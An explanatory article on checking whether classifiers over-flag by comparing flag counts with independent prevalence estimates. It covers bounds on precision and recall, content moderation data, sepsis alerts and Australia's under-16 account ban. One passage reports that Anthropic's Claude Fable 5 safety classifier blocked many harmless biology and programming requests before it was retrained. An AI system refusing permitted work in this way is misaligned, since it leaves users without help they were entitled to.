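# Checking a Classifier's Flag Volume Against Independent Estimates of Prevalence

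## What the check compares and what counts as overreach

A classifier sorts cases into those that belong to a class and those that do not, and it flags the ones it assigns to the class. Email providers use classifiers to find spam, and hospitals use them to screen for disease. People outside the organisation that runs a classifier can rarely inspect its individual decisions, but they can often find out how many cases it flags. If they also know roughly how common the targeted thing is, they can compare the two numbers.

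Suppose a social network has 10,000 accounts, and its system for catching fake accounts flags 4% of them. Independent researchers estimate that 1% of the accounts are fake. The system flags four times that many, so an outsider will suspect that many of the flagged accounts are genuine.

### The basic quantities

Suppose someone now checks all 10,000 accounts by hand. Each account falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is fake and whether the system flagged it.

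| | Fake | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 320 (false positives) | 400 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 9,580 (true negatives) | 9,600 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Five quantities follow from these counts.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate (q) | Share of all cases examined that the classifier flags | 400 / 10,000 = 4% |
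| Prevalence (π) | Share of all cases that truly belong to the targeted class | 100 / 10,000 = 1% |
| Recall (r) | Share of true cases that the classifier flags | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| False positive rate (f) | Share of cases outside the class that the classifier flags all the same | 320 / 9,900 = 3.2% |
| Precision | Share of flags that are correct | 80 / 400 = 20% |

Flag volume is the flag rate expressed as a count, here 400 accounts. Prevalence is also called the base rate. Doctors call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value". They prefer to report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate f (96.8% here).

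The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 320 wrongly flagged accounts. Those accounts are 3.2% of all genuine accounts, which is the false positive rate, and 80% of all flags, which means precision is 20%. An operator could truthfully tell the public that its system leaves about 97% of genuine users alone, even though most of its flags are wrong.

A single equation links the flag rate to the other quantities:

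q = rπ + f(1 − π)

The term rπ is the share of all cases that are in the class and flagged, here 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008, or 80 accounts. The term f(1 − π) is the share of all cases that are outside the class but flagged, here 0.0323 × 0.99 ≈ 0.032, or 320 accounts. They add up to 0.04, or 400 flags. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any classifier, provided that all four quantities describe the same set of cases.

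Several disciplines rely on this equation. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive it for epidemiology from the law of total probability. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) gives the same equation in machine-learning notation, with "true-positive rate" in place of sensitivity.

Edwards and colleagues also work through a real case. In a health survey in East Africa, 225 pregnant participants took a rapid HIV test and 12 of them, or 5.3%, tested positive. A separate validation study of a rapid test commonly used in the region found a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. Those error rates imply a true prevalence of about 2.4%. By the identity, roughly five of the twelve positives were true and seven were false. The prevalence estimate is imprecise, since the validation study included only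 32 uninfected people and the standard error, 3.7 percentage points, is larger than the estimate itself. But the example illustrates how more than half of a test's positive results can be false when the disease is rare, even if the test wrongly flags only 3% of uninfected people.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, rπ/q. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives this formula alongside the identity. Precision therefore depends on prevalence as well as on the quality of the classifier. If 10% of the accounts on the invented network were fake, and the system kept the same recall and false positive rate, it would flag 800 fake accounts and about 291 genuine ones, and its precision would rise from 20% to 73%.

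Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is much less useful here. The hypothetical system is right about 9,660 of 10,000 accounts, so it is 96.6% accurate, but a system that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

### Error and breadth

"Overreach" can mean two things. A system overreaches by error when it flags cases outside the class it is meant to catch. It overreaches by breadth when it correctly applies a definition of that class that its operators have made too broad.

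Suppose the network's rules require every account to carry its holder's legal name. The outside researchers counted as fake only those accounts with no real person behind them, and found 100. The network's rule also prohibits 375 accounts held by people who use a stage name or a pseudonym, so 475 accounts are in violation. Of the 400 flagged accounts, 80 have no real person behind them, 300 belong to people using pseudonyms, and 20 break no rule.

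| | Researchers' definition | Network's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the class | 100 | 475 |
| Prevalence | 1% | 4.75% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Precision | 20% | 95% |
| Flag rate | 4% | 4% |

The identity holds in both columns, and the flag rate is the same in both. The network can be right that its precision is 95% even though the researchers are also right that four-fifths of the flagged accounts are not fake. They disagree about whether the rule should cover 300 of those accounts. A better classifier would avoid flagging the 20 accounts that break no rule, but it would still flag the 300 unless the rule were narrowed. Counting flags cannot settle whether the rule is too wide, because that is a judgement about what the network ought to forbid.

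Real volume figures mix error and breadth in the same way. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, looks at Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity, which roughly doubled in late 2024 to 66.6 million in a quarter. Several changes could each have increased the number of flags. Users may have posted more violating material, which would raise π. Meta's systems may have become better at catching it, which would raise r, or begun to block more innocent material, which would raise f. A wider policy could also have raised π by counting previously allowed material as violating.

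Davy tries to separate the explanations with data on appeals. The number of appeals stayed level in that period while the number of successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that at least some of the extra actions were mistakes. The data can't show how many, because many people whose posts disappear never appeal, and willingness to appeal varies between groups. Successful appeals are also unlikely to reveal that a policy is too broad if the reviewer applies the same policy.

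Differences in breadth make it hard to compare platforms' figures with outside evidence, because that evidence often concerns illegal content and the platforms mostly enforce their own terms. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, studied the eight largest social media platforms in the European Union and found that most reported no actions taken on their own initiative on grounds of illegality. LinkedIn and Pinterest file content that breaks both the law and their rules under their rules. Only Snapchat systematically marked which of its terms-based actions also involved illegal content, and it marked 28.9% of them. Someone who compared Snapchat's total with an estimate of how much illegal material circulates there would find a large gap, even if Snapchat had made no mistakes.

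### Who holds which data

An outsider who could examine a fair sample of flagged cases could label them and calculate precision directly, without starting from volume. Operators rarely allow this, and they mostly publish counts.

The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires such counts. Online services must publish data on their content moderation at least once a year, and the largest platforms and search engines must do so twice a year. The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. Trujillo and colleagues collected 630 million of these records from the eight platforms for the second half of 2025.

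Even these counts can differ widely between sources. For actions YouTube took on its own initiative under its terms, excluding advertisements, the public database held 0.17 million records, while YouTube's own report listed 29.95 million.

AI companies sometimes release a volume figure too. In June 2026, Tech Jack Solutions (2026) relayed early data from Anthropic, in which a safety classifier on its language model Claude Fable 5 triggered a fallback from the model's normal operation in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Developers complained that the classifier also reacted to ordinary programming questions, but nobody had quantified how often this happened.

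The operator keeps the labelled cases. Meta's *Precision* explains that reviewers label a sample of the content the company has acted on as violating or not, and the violating share is the estimate of precision. The company then combines precision with the volume of actions to get the number of wrongful removals, separately for each type of violation. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that this is because the volumes differ so much. Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter and on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, so an overall precision figure would mostly reflect spam and be wrong for the smaller category. An outsider has the volumes but cannot draw the samples. Because the reviewers label according to Meta's own policies, the method measures errors in applying those policies but not how broad the policies are.

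Davy faults Meta for not publishing estimates of its precision. The company has since begun to release some results, which are easy to misread. People produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta removed less than 1% of it for violating its policies, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). It removed less than 0.1% incorrectly, as its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) restates the finding. In the identity, the 1% is a ceiling on q and the 0.1% is a ceiling on f(1 − π). Both are shares of everything posted, so on 100 billion posts, 0.1% would be 100 million wrongful removals. The 0.1% is not the share of removals that were wrong, and dividing one ceiling by the other does not give that share.

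European law calls for error rates. The implementing regulation, as reproduced by Lexaris, an online collection of legislation, includes a reporting template with fields for the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation. It leaves providers to describe how they calculated these figures. Davy considers the information published so far on error rates "essentially meaningless", and the first harmonised reports give some support to that view. Trujillo and colleagues list an overall precision of 86% or more for every platform. Recall ranges from 98.65% at X to 0.15% for user content on YouTube, where reported accuracy is nonetheless 98.9%.

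The figures also seem to rest on very different sets of cases. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine how common violations were in the set they were measured on. TikTok reported an accuracy of 0.918, a precision of 0.976 and a recall of 0.938, which means 0.085 mistakes per violating item (0.062 missed items and 0.023 false flags). Since mistakes make up 0.082 of all decisions, about 96% of the items in the set must be violations. The same calculation gives at most about 1% for Facebook (1.00, 0.96 and 0.52). For Snapchat (0.84, 0.94 and 0.95) it gives more than 100%, so the three numbers cannot describe a single set of cases. High precision is easy to achieve when nearly every item breaks the rules, so TikTok's 97.6% is a poor guide to how its system performs on all uploads.

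Outsiders cannot test conflicting claims about a classifier's accuracy without access to the labelled posts. In November 2026, Meta employees told *The Guardian* that the company's AI moderation often removed posts it should have left up, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more real violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

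Comparing volume with prevalence is attractive because it needs no such access. The operator or a regulator has often published the volume already, and an estimate of prevalence may come from a survey, a random sample or another source independent of the classifier. The comparison takes little effort and does not require the operator's cooperation. It remains to be established whether a flag volume well above an independent estimate of prevalence is sound evidence of overreach, whether that overreach is error or breadth, and whether the comparison is reliable enough to serve as an external audit.

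## What flag volume and prevalence can prove about false flags

The invented social network has 100 fake accounts, and its system flags 400 accounts. Even if the system caught all 100 fakes, the other 300 flags would be on genuine accounts. An outsider can therefore conclude, without seeing any of the flagged accounts, that at least three-quarters of the flags are wrong. The system actually misses 20 of the fakes, so 320 flags are wrong.

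### More flags than true cases

More generally, let t be the share of all cases that are both flagged and truly in the class, which is the term rπ in the identity. This overlap cannot be larger than the group of flagged cases or the group of true cases, so t cannot exceed q or π.

Precision is t/q. Replacing t with π, the largest value it could have when flags outnumber true cases, gives an upper limit:

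precision ≤ π/q

All other flags are false, so:

share of flags that are false ≥ 1 − π/q

The false positive rate has a lower limit too. False flags make up q − t of all cases, and cases outside the class make up 1 − π, so f = (q − t)/(1 − π). This is smallest when t equals π:

f ≥ (q − π)/(1 − π)

On the network, q is 4% and π is 1%, so precision is at most 25% and the false positive rate f is at least 3/99, or 3.0%. The hand count of all 10,000 accounts gave a precision of 20% and a false positive rate of 3.2%, so both limits hold and are close to the measured values.

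Statisticians call limits of this kind Fréchet bounds. They require no knowledge of how the classifier works or which cases it tends to get wrong, but they depend on the definition used to measure π. Under the network's own rule, which also covers pseudonyms, prevalence is 4.75% instead of 1%. That is higher than the flag rate, so the outsider can no longer show that any flag is false.

The overlap also has a minimum, but it is zero for anything rare and matters only when the class is very common. If q and π add up to more than 100%, some flags must be correct. For example, TikTok's reported error rates imply that about 96% of the items in its test set broke the rules and that its system flagged about 93% of all items. Only about 4% of the items were innocent, so even if the system had flagged all of them, its precision would have been about 96%. The 97.6% that TikTok reported was therefore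 close to the lowest possible value.

### Flag rates at or below prevalence

If a classifier flags fewer cases than truly exist, π/q is greater than 100% and places no limit on precision. The comparison limits recall instead. Since t cannot exceed q, and recall is t/π:

recall ≤ q/π

A system that flags 50 accounts on a network with 100 fakes must miss at least half of the fakes. Any number of its flags, from none to all 50, could be wrong.

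The same is true when the two numbers match exactly. Suppose π is 1% and three systems each flag 100 of the network's 10,000 accounts, so q is also 1%.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fake accounts flagged | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Genuine accounts flagged | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Precision | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Recall | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

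An outsider who knows only the flag rate and prevalence can't distinguish System A, which is perfect, from System C, which is wrong on every flag. Precision and recall are equal whenever q equals π, but their shared value can be high or low. A system that flagged 100 accounts at random would catch one fake on average.

A flag volume that matches prevalence is therefore no evidence that a classifier works well. A match is also easy to produce, because most classifiers score each case and flag those above a threshold. An operator who knows the accepted prevalence figure can move the threshold until the volume matches it, however badly the classifier ranks the cases.

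q and π each give the size of one group, but precision depends on how much the two groups overlap. *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (2023) formalizes this problem for classifiers whose cases lack true labels. Precision and recall both depend on the probability that a case is flagged and also truly positive. Without the labels, an evaluator can only estimate a lower and an upper bound for that probability.

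### What recall adds

Recall determines the missing overlap, so precision is rπ/q, the upper limit π/q multiplied by recall. The network's system has a recall of 80%, and 80% of 25% is 20%, the precision found by the hand count. The limit π/q is therefore the precision the system would have if it missed nothing, which is the most favourable assumption an outsider can make.

The relationship is even simpler in counts:

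false flags = flags − true cases + missed cases

On the network this is 400 − 100 + 20 = 320 false flags. With the number of flags fixed, every true case the system misses means one more false flag.

Knowing the system's recall also makes the comparison useful when there are fewer flags than fake accounts. Suppose again that the system flags 50 accounts and 100 are fake, and that its recall is known to be 10%. It has caught 10 fakes, so the other 40 flags are wrong.

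Outsiders seldom know recall exactly, but they may be able to limit it. Researchers might have their own list of confirmed fake accounts and could check how many of them the system has flagged. *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* (2015) analyses a similar position, in which an evaluator has some known positives and knows how many more are hidden among the unlabelled cases, but not which ones they are. The paper proves that an upper limit on recall among the hidden positives is enough to give a lower limit on the false positive rate. In the notation used here, if recall is at most R, then:

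f ≥ (q − Rπ)/(1 − π)

The estimate of recall depends on how the researchers compiled their list of fakes. If the list contains mostly crude, obvious fakes, the system will probably catch a larger share of them than of fakes in general. The researchers will then overestimate recall, and therefore precision, in the operator's favour. A list built from user complaints about fakes that are still online consists largely of cases the system missed, so it would lead the researchers to underestimate both.

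Operators can use the same algebra to work out how many false alarms they can afford. *Partial VOROS* (2025), a paper on judging classifiers under practical constraints, starts from a minimum precision, α, which an operator could set by asking the people affected how many false alarms they would tolerate. A classifier meets that minimum only if:

r ≥ [α/(1 − α)] × [(1 − π)/π] × f

Suppose the network wants at least half its flags to be correct (α = 50%) and prevalence π is 1%. Recall must then be at least 99 times the false positive rate. At 80% recall, the system could wrongly flag no more than about 0.8% of genuine accounts, but it flags 3.2%. Solving the inequality for π instead gives the prevalence required to meet the target, which is useful when people disagree about how common the class is.

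### A test on hospital sepsis alerts

A medical alert system shows how these limits work in practice. Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that can damage organs, and doctors try to treat it early. Epic Systems, an American medical records software company, built a model that predicts which patients will develop it. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by 2021, when Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent validation in *JAMA Internal Medicine*.

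The team reviewed 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at the university's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. They identified the true cases from medical records, using both the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance criteria and diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, they also removed scores for patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had intervened.

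Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%), according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which supported the research. The model generated alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases.

From the two rounded percentages alone, precision could be at most 7/18, or 39%. The exact counts lower this limit to 37%, so at least 4,419 alerts were false. Measured precision was much lower, at 12%. The model caught 843 cases, so 6,128 of its alerts were false, and doctors would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

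The gap is entirely due to recall. The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 33% of the 37% maximum precision is 12%, the actual precision. The outsider's minimum of 4,419 false alerts is 1,709 below the true number because the model missed 1,709 cases.

If the 4,419 alerts that had to be false were the only false ones, the false positive rate across the 35,903 hospitalisations without sepsis would be 12%. The measured rate was 17%.

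The outsider would have been right that most of the alerts were false, but would have put the minimum at 63% when the true share was 88%. Getting from 63% to 88% requires the recall figure, which came from full access to patient records. An outsider would probably have had to use the developer's recall figure, and if that had been too high, the estimate of precision would have been too high as well.

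These error rates also depend on what the researchers counted as sepsis. Epic had developed the model using cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh considered billing codes too imprecise, but told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis used a different definition and was not wrong.

The comparison is a much weaker warning of false flags when the alert rate is close to prevalence. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim et al., 2024) tested the same version of the model on 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in the Houston area in 2023. Alerts appeared in 4.9% of visits, and 3.7% of visits involved sepsis at some point during the hospital stay.

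| | Michigan | Houston |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 18.1% | 4.9% |
| Prevalence | 6.6% | 3.7% |
| Highest possible precision, from q and π | 37% | 76% |
| Measured precision | 12% | 31% |
| Lowest possible false positive rate, from q and π | 12.3% | 1.2% |
| Measured false positive rate | 17.1% | 3.5% |
| Recall | 33.0% | 41.5% |

An outsider who knew only the two rates could show that at least about a quarter of the Houston alerts were false, but the actual share was 69%. The difference between the rates accounts for only the 1,750 alerts in excess of the number of sepsis cases. The model also missed 3,180 cases, so another 3,180 alerts were false, for a total of 4,930.

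Even the measured precision may be too high. The alerts were live throughout the study, and Ostermayer and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may have prompted doctors to order blood cultures and antibiotics. Those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so an alert could contribute to a patient being counted as a sepsis case. Precision drops below 8% if an alert counts as correct only when sepsis followed within six hours.

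### Which end of a range to use

Prevalence estimates usually come with a range, and a claim about false flags can hold at one end of the range but not the other. The upper limit on precision, π/q, rises with prevalence, so anyone who wants to show that a system flags too much must use the highest plausible prevalence. If the claim holds there, it also holds at every lower figure in the range.

Suppose researchers estimate that 1% of accounts on the network are fake, with a plausible range of 0.5% to 2.5%. The central estimate implies that at least 75% of flags are false, and the bottom of the range implies at least 87.5%. The researchers can defend only the minimum from the top of the range, 37.5%.

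Epic released a newer version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. At the alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site, precision was between 13% and 26%. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar per-patient precision of 14.5% in a separate set of 31,951 hospitalisations.

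The sepsis rate ranged from 2.2% to 7.1% across the four systems. At Oregon Health & Science University, the model flagged about 15% of encounters, as calculated from the reported recall, specificity and sepsis rate. Its precision there was 26%, so 74% of alerts were false. An outsider who knew the Oregon flag rate but not the local sepsis rate would have to choose a sepsis rate from the other evidence.

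| Prevalence figure used | Conclusion about the Oregon alerts | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2%, the lowest of the four sites | At least 85% are false | No |
| 3.3%, the average across all encounters | At least 78% are false | No |
| 7.1%, the highest of the four sites | At least 53% are false | Yes |

The arithmetic in every row of the table is correct. But sepsis was more common in Oregon than the lowest figure and even the average, so using either one leads to a false accusation. Using the highest figure leads to a weaker but true conclusion.

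Estimates of prevalence can differ even within one hospital, depending on which patients are counted. Wong and colleagues report a baseline sepsis rate of 5.9% at Michigan, which falls to 4.1% once they exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available. At the 60% recall threshold, the model flagged roughly 19% of encounters there. The lower rate implies that at least 78% of those alerts were false, and the higher rate implies at least 69%. An outsider unsure which rate applied could safely say that at least 69% were false, and the measured share was 87%.

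A critic who claims that a system misses too much must instead use the low end of the prevalence range. The upper limit on recall, q/π, is highest there, so that limit holds for every prevalence in the range. On a network where 0.5% to 2.5% of accounts are fake, a system that flags 0.4% of accounts could catch as many as 80% of the fakes.

Uncertainty in the other quantities calls for the same caution. If the flag rate is itself an estimate, a claim of overreach should use its lowest plausible value, and if recall enters the calculation, it should use the highest:

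share of flags that are false ≥ 1 − (highest r × highest π)/(lowest q)

If nothing is known about recall, its highest value is 100% and the formula reduces to the earlier limit.

Allowing for uncertainty in the prevalence estimate sometimes leaves no proof that any flags are false. In the East African HIV survey from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of participants tested positive, while estimated prevalence was 2.4%. If that estimate were exact, at least 55% of the positive results would be false. But two standard errors above the estimate is 9.8%, which is higher than the share who tested positive, so the two figures are compatible with every positive result being correct.

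### Published ceilings on the flag rate

Operators sometimes announce that their system flags less than a certain share of cases. This gives an upper bound on q, but precision is at most π/q, so an outsider needs a lower bound on q to limit how high precision could be.

Anthropic's figure for how often Claude Fable 5's safeguards trigger, less than 5% of sessions on average, is of this kind. These safeguards pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and certain other topics to a less capable model. At the launch in June, Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests and were stricter than ideal.

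Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of sessions contain a request the classifier is meant to catch. The published figure is compatible with any of the following flag rates.

| Actual flag rate | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|
| 4.9% | 20% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 100% |

An outsider who read "less than 5%" as 5% would conclude that at least 80% of the flags were false. But if the safeguards actually triggered in 1% of sessions, there might be no false flags. An exact rate, or a statement that the safeguards trigger in at least 2% of sessions, would let the outsider calculate a useful minimum for the share of flags that are false.

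The ceiling does limit the false positive rate f. False flags can't outnumber all flags, so f is at most q/(1 − π). With prevalence at 1%, fewer than about 5.1% of harmless sessions could have triggered the safeguards. That may reassure the average user, but nearly all of the flags could still be false.

Anthropic's later announcement, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), suggests that many of the flagged queries were harmless. It explains that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and expected many false positives. In August the company retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. If the new classifier still caught everything it was meant to catch on the same traffic, at least 85% of the earlier biology flags were unnecessary under the new rules, and their precision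 was at most 15%. However, Anthropic verified only that the new classifier would "generally" still trigger on harmful and dual-use research requests, so it may miss some that the old one caught.

Some of those flags were errors, but the original classifier was also designed to flag a safety margin of requests that the company considered very likely to be benign. The burden fell mostly on biology users, which an average over all sessions would hardly show.

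An outsider cannot use percentage reductions in place of the missing flag rate either. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and that some users could see roughly 60% fewer for cybersecurity. Even if all interventions had fallen by 60%, a rate that began below 5% would now be below 2%, and the outsider would still have no minimum flag rate from which to calculate a limit on precision.

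## Matching units, population, period and definition

The upper limit on precision, π/q, holds only when the flag rate and the prevalence figure describe the same set of cases. An outsider usually takes the two from different sources, which may count different things, include different people, cover different periods or define the class differently. Any of these mismatches can make an accurate classifier appear to flag far too much or hide the mistakes of a bad one.

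### Units

On the invented social network, 100 of the 10,000 accounts are fake. Suppose each fake account sends 100 messages a day and each genuine account sends 10. Fake accounts are 1% of all accounts but send 10,000 of the 109,000 messages, or 9.2%. A filter that flagged exactly the messages from fake accounts would make no mistakes. An outsider who compared its 9.2% flag rate with the 1% prevalence of fake accounts would wrongly conclude that at least 89% of the flags were false.

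Operators may count messages, sessions, accounts or people, and some weight each item by how often users viewed it. To convert from people to items, an outsider needs to know how many items each person in the targeted class produces. The average for all users can be wrong for that class, because spammers, for example, send more messages than other people.

Error rates also depend on the unit. Suppose a school runs every essay through a detector of AI-written text and investigates any student who has at least one essay flagged. The detector wrongly flags 1% of the essays that students wrote themselves. An honest student who submits k essays escapes only if the detector passes all of them, so the chance of at least one false flag is:

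1 − (1 − f)^k

| Items per person (k) | Chance of a false flag if f = 0.1% | Chance of a false flag if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which they rarely are. A student whose style resembles a chatbot's may trigger the detector repeatedly while others never do. The share of students falsely flagged at least once is f if the false flags always fall on the same students, and k × f if no student receives more than one. For 20 essays per student and a 1% false positive rate per essay, the true share lies between 1% and 20%, and assuming independence gives 18%.

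A person's extra items also give the detector more chances to catch real cases. Suppose the school has 1,000 students who each submit 20 essays, and 50 of the students use AI for five essays each. The detector catches half of the AI-written essays, and its errors are independent.

| | Counting essays | Counting students |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 1.25% | 5% |
| Flag rate | 1.6% | 22% |
| Recall | 50% | 97% |
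| False positive rate | 1% | 18% |
| Precision | 39% | 22% |

The classifier flagged 22% of students, but only 5% used AI, so at least 77% of the flagged students did not use it. An outsider who compared the 5% with the share of essays flagged, 1.6%, would see no sign of these false flags.

Continuous monitoring can make k very large. The sepsis model at the University of Michigan rescored patients every 15 minutes, so it had 480 chances to raise an alert during a five-day stay. Its measured false positive rate was 17% per hospitalisation, and the rate per score would probably have been much lower. Anthropic's published ceiling of 5% for Claude Fable 5's safeguards is also per session. If fallbacks occurred independently in 5% of sessions, 64% of people with 20 sessions would encounter at least one.

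### Population, period and definition

A network may screen a different group from the one researchers studied. Suppose researchers find that 1% of established accounts are fake, but the network screens only new registrations, of which 20% are fake. If it flags 180 of 1,000 registrations, its flag rate is 18%. Comparing that rate with the 1% estimate would suggest that at least 94% of the flags were false, but all 180 could be correct because about 200 of the registrations are fake.

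Prevalence is usually measured at a single point in time, while operators add up flags over months, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Suppose a network of 10,000 accounts removes all 100 of its fake accounts every month, and spammers immediately register 100 new ones. Prevalence at the start of each month is 1%, but the network correctly removes 1,200 accounts in a year, equal to 12% of its size. Over any period, the number of true cases available to flag is the number at the start plus the number of new arrivals. An operator may also flag, restore and flag the same account again, which adds to the flag count without adding a case.

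Definitions can differ because people disagree about the rule, as with the network's ban on pseudonyms. They can also differ because of how a survey question is worded, even when people agree on the rule. *Early days, early insights* (2026), a survey by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that 52.4% of children aged 10 to 15 had recently used social media through their own account in late 2025. But 85.9% had used it in some way, many of them without logging in or through someone else's account. An outsider checking a ban on accounts would overstate prevalence by nearly two-thirds if they used the 85.9% figure.

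### Australia's under-16 account restrictions

The figures on Australia's social media ban contain all four mismatches. Since 10 December 2025, social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. Ten platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of that month, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. Only about 2.5 million Australians are aged 8 to 15, according to PBS's *Social media platforms removed 4.7 million accounts after Australia banned them*.

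In January and February, the regulator eSafety surveyed 898 parents of children in that age group for *Under the new age restrictions* (2026). According to the parents, 49.7% of the children had an account on at least one of the ten platforms before the ban, and 31.3% had one afterwards. For 2.5 million children, those shares equal about 1.24 million and 0.78 million, a fall of 0.46 million.

| Children | Number | Accounts per child needed to reach 4.7 million |
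|---|---|---|
| All aged 8 to 15 | 2.5 million | 1.9 |
| Had an account before the ban | 1.24 million | 3.8 |
| Fall in the number with any account | 0.46 million | 10.2 |

An average of 3.8 accounts per account-holding child would mean that those children lost 3.8 accounts each, but most kept at least some. Among parents whose child had been on a given platform, the share who said the child still had an account there was about seven in ten for each of Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok, 64% for Facebook and 49% for YouTube. The last row of the table errs in the opposite direction because it excludes children who lost one account but kept another.

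Adding up the parents' answers for each platform deals with that problem. The ten percentages sum to 131% before the ban, or about 3.3 million child-platform pairs, so a child with any account was on 2.6 platforms on average. Afterwards they sum to 81%, or 2.0 million pairs. Each of the 1.25 million lost pairs would have to represent 3.8 removed accounts. Platforms did not cause all of these losses. When eSafety asked why a child no longer had an account, 36% of the parents said the child had closed it and 27% said a parent had.

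Sampling error cannot explain a gap this large. With 898 parents, the margin of error for the share of children with an account is about three percentage points either way.

The 4.7 million removals also exceed the 3.3 million combinations that existed before the ban, but the two figures use different units. A child with three Instagram accounts counts three times in the platforms' total and once in the survey. So putting these figures into the formula for the minimum share of false flags doesn't establish that at least 30% of the restrictions affected people who were 16 or older. The calculation needs the number of accounts that children held, which PBS reported was unknown.

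A few companies have published their own totals, so we can tell where part of the gap lies. Bloomberg's *Meta Shuts 550,000 Accounts on Australia’s Kids Social Media Ban* (2026) gives Meta's first figures by platform. Snapchat announced in February that it had locked or disabled more than 415,000 accounts, and EFTM (2026), an Australian technology site, asked where the others were.

| Platform | Accounts removed or restricted | Children with an account before, from the parent survey | Fall in children with an account |
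|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 330,000 | 505,000 | 158,000 |
| Facebook | 173,000 | 345,000 | 125,000 |
| Threads | 40,000 | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Snapchat | 415,000 | 683,000 | 210,000 |
| The other six, combined | about 3.7 million | 1.7 million | 0.7 million |

Removals on Instagram, Facebook and Snapchat were well below the number of children with accounts, so the comparison gives no evidence of overreach on those platforms. The Threads row is based on the answers of 11 parents. Nearly all of the excess comes from the six platforms without published totals, and YouTube and TikTok account for about nine-tenths of the children's accounts on those six. The 3.7 million figure is approximate because Snapchat reported its number later than the others.

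### What remains unexplained

eSafety's March compliance update, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), gives several reasons why the account total exceeds the number of children. Many people have more than one account. Platforms also had to remove inactive accounts, because a child could otherwise have switched to a spare. Some companies use one login for several services, as Google does for Gmail and YouTube, and must block the restricted service even for a child who has never tried to use it. Such logins could explain much of the excess, but eSafety is keeping the breakdown by platform confidential during its investigations.

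Parents may also not know what accounts their children have. eSafety found that, among children who had recently used social media, the share whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23.3% before the ban to 33.3% in March and April 2026. The parent survey may therefore understate how many children had accounts and overstate how many gave them up. When eSafety asked 803 children aged 10 to 15, the share with their own account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. That is a drop of 10 points, compared with 18 in the parent survey. The surveys also covered different ages, and the children's figures include only accounts on platforms they had used in the previous four weeks.

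Hidden accounts cannot explain the whole gap. If parents had missed a third of all children with accounts, the true number before the ban would have been about 1.9 million, and the platforms would still have removed 2.5 accounts per child. When the children themselves were asked, 34.7% of those who had an account before the ban said a platform had shut one down because of the new law. That share of 1.24 million children is about 430,000, or 11 removed accounts each. Children would probably not have noticed losing an account they had forgotten or never used.

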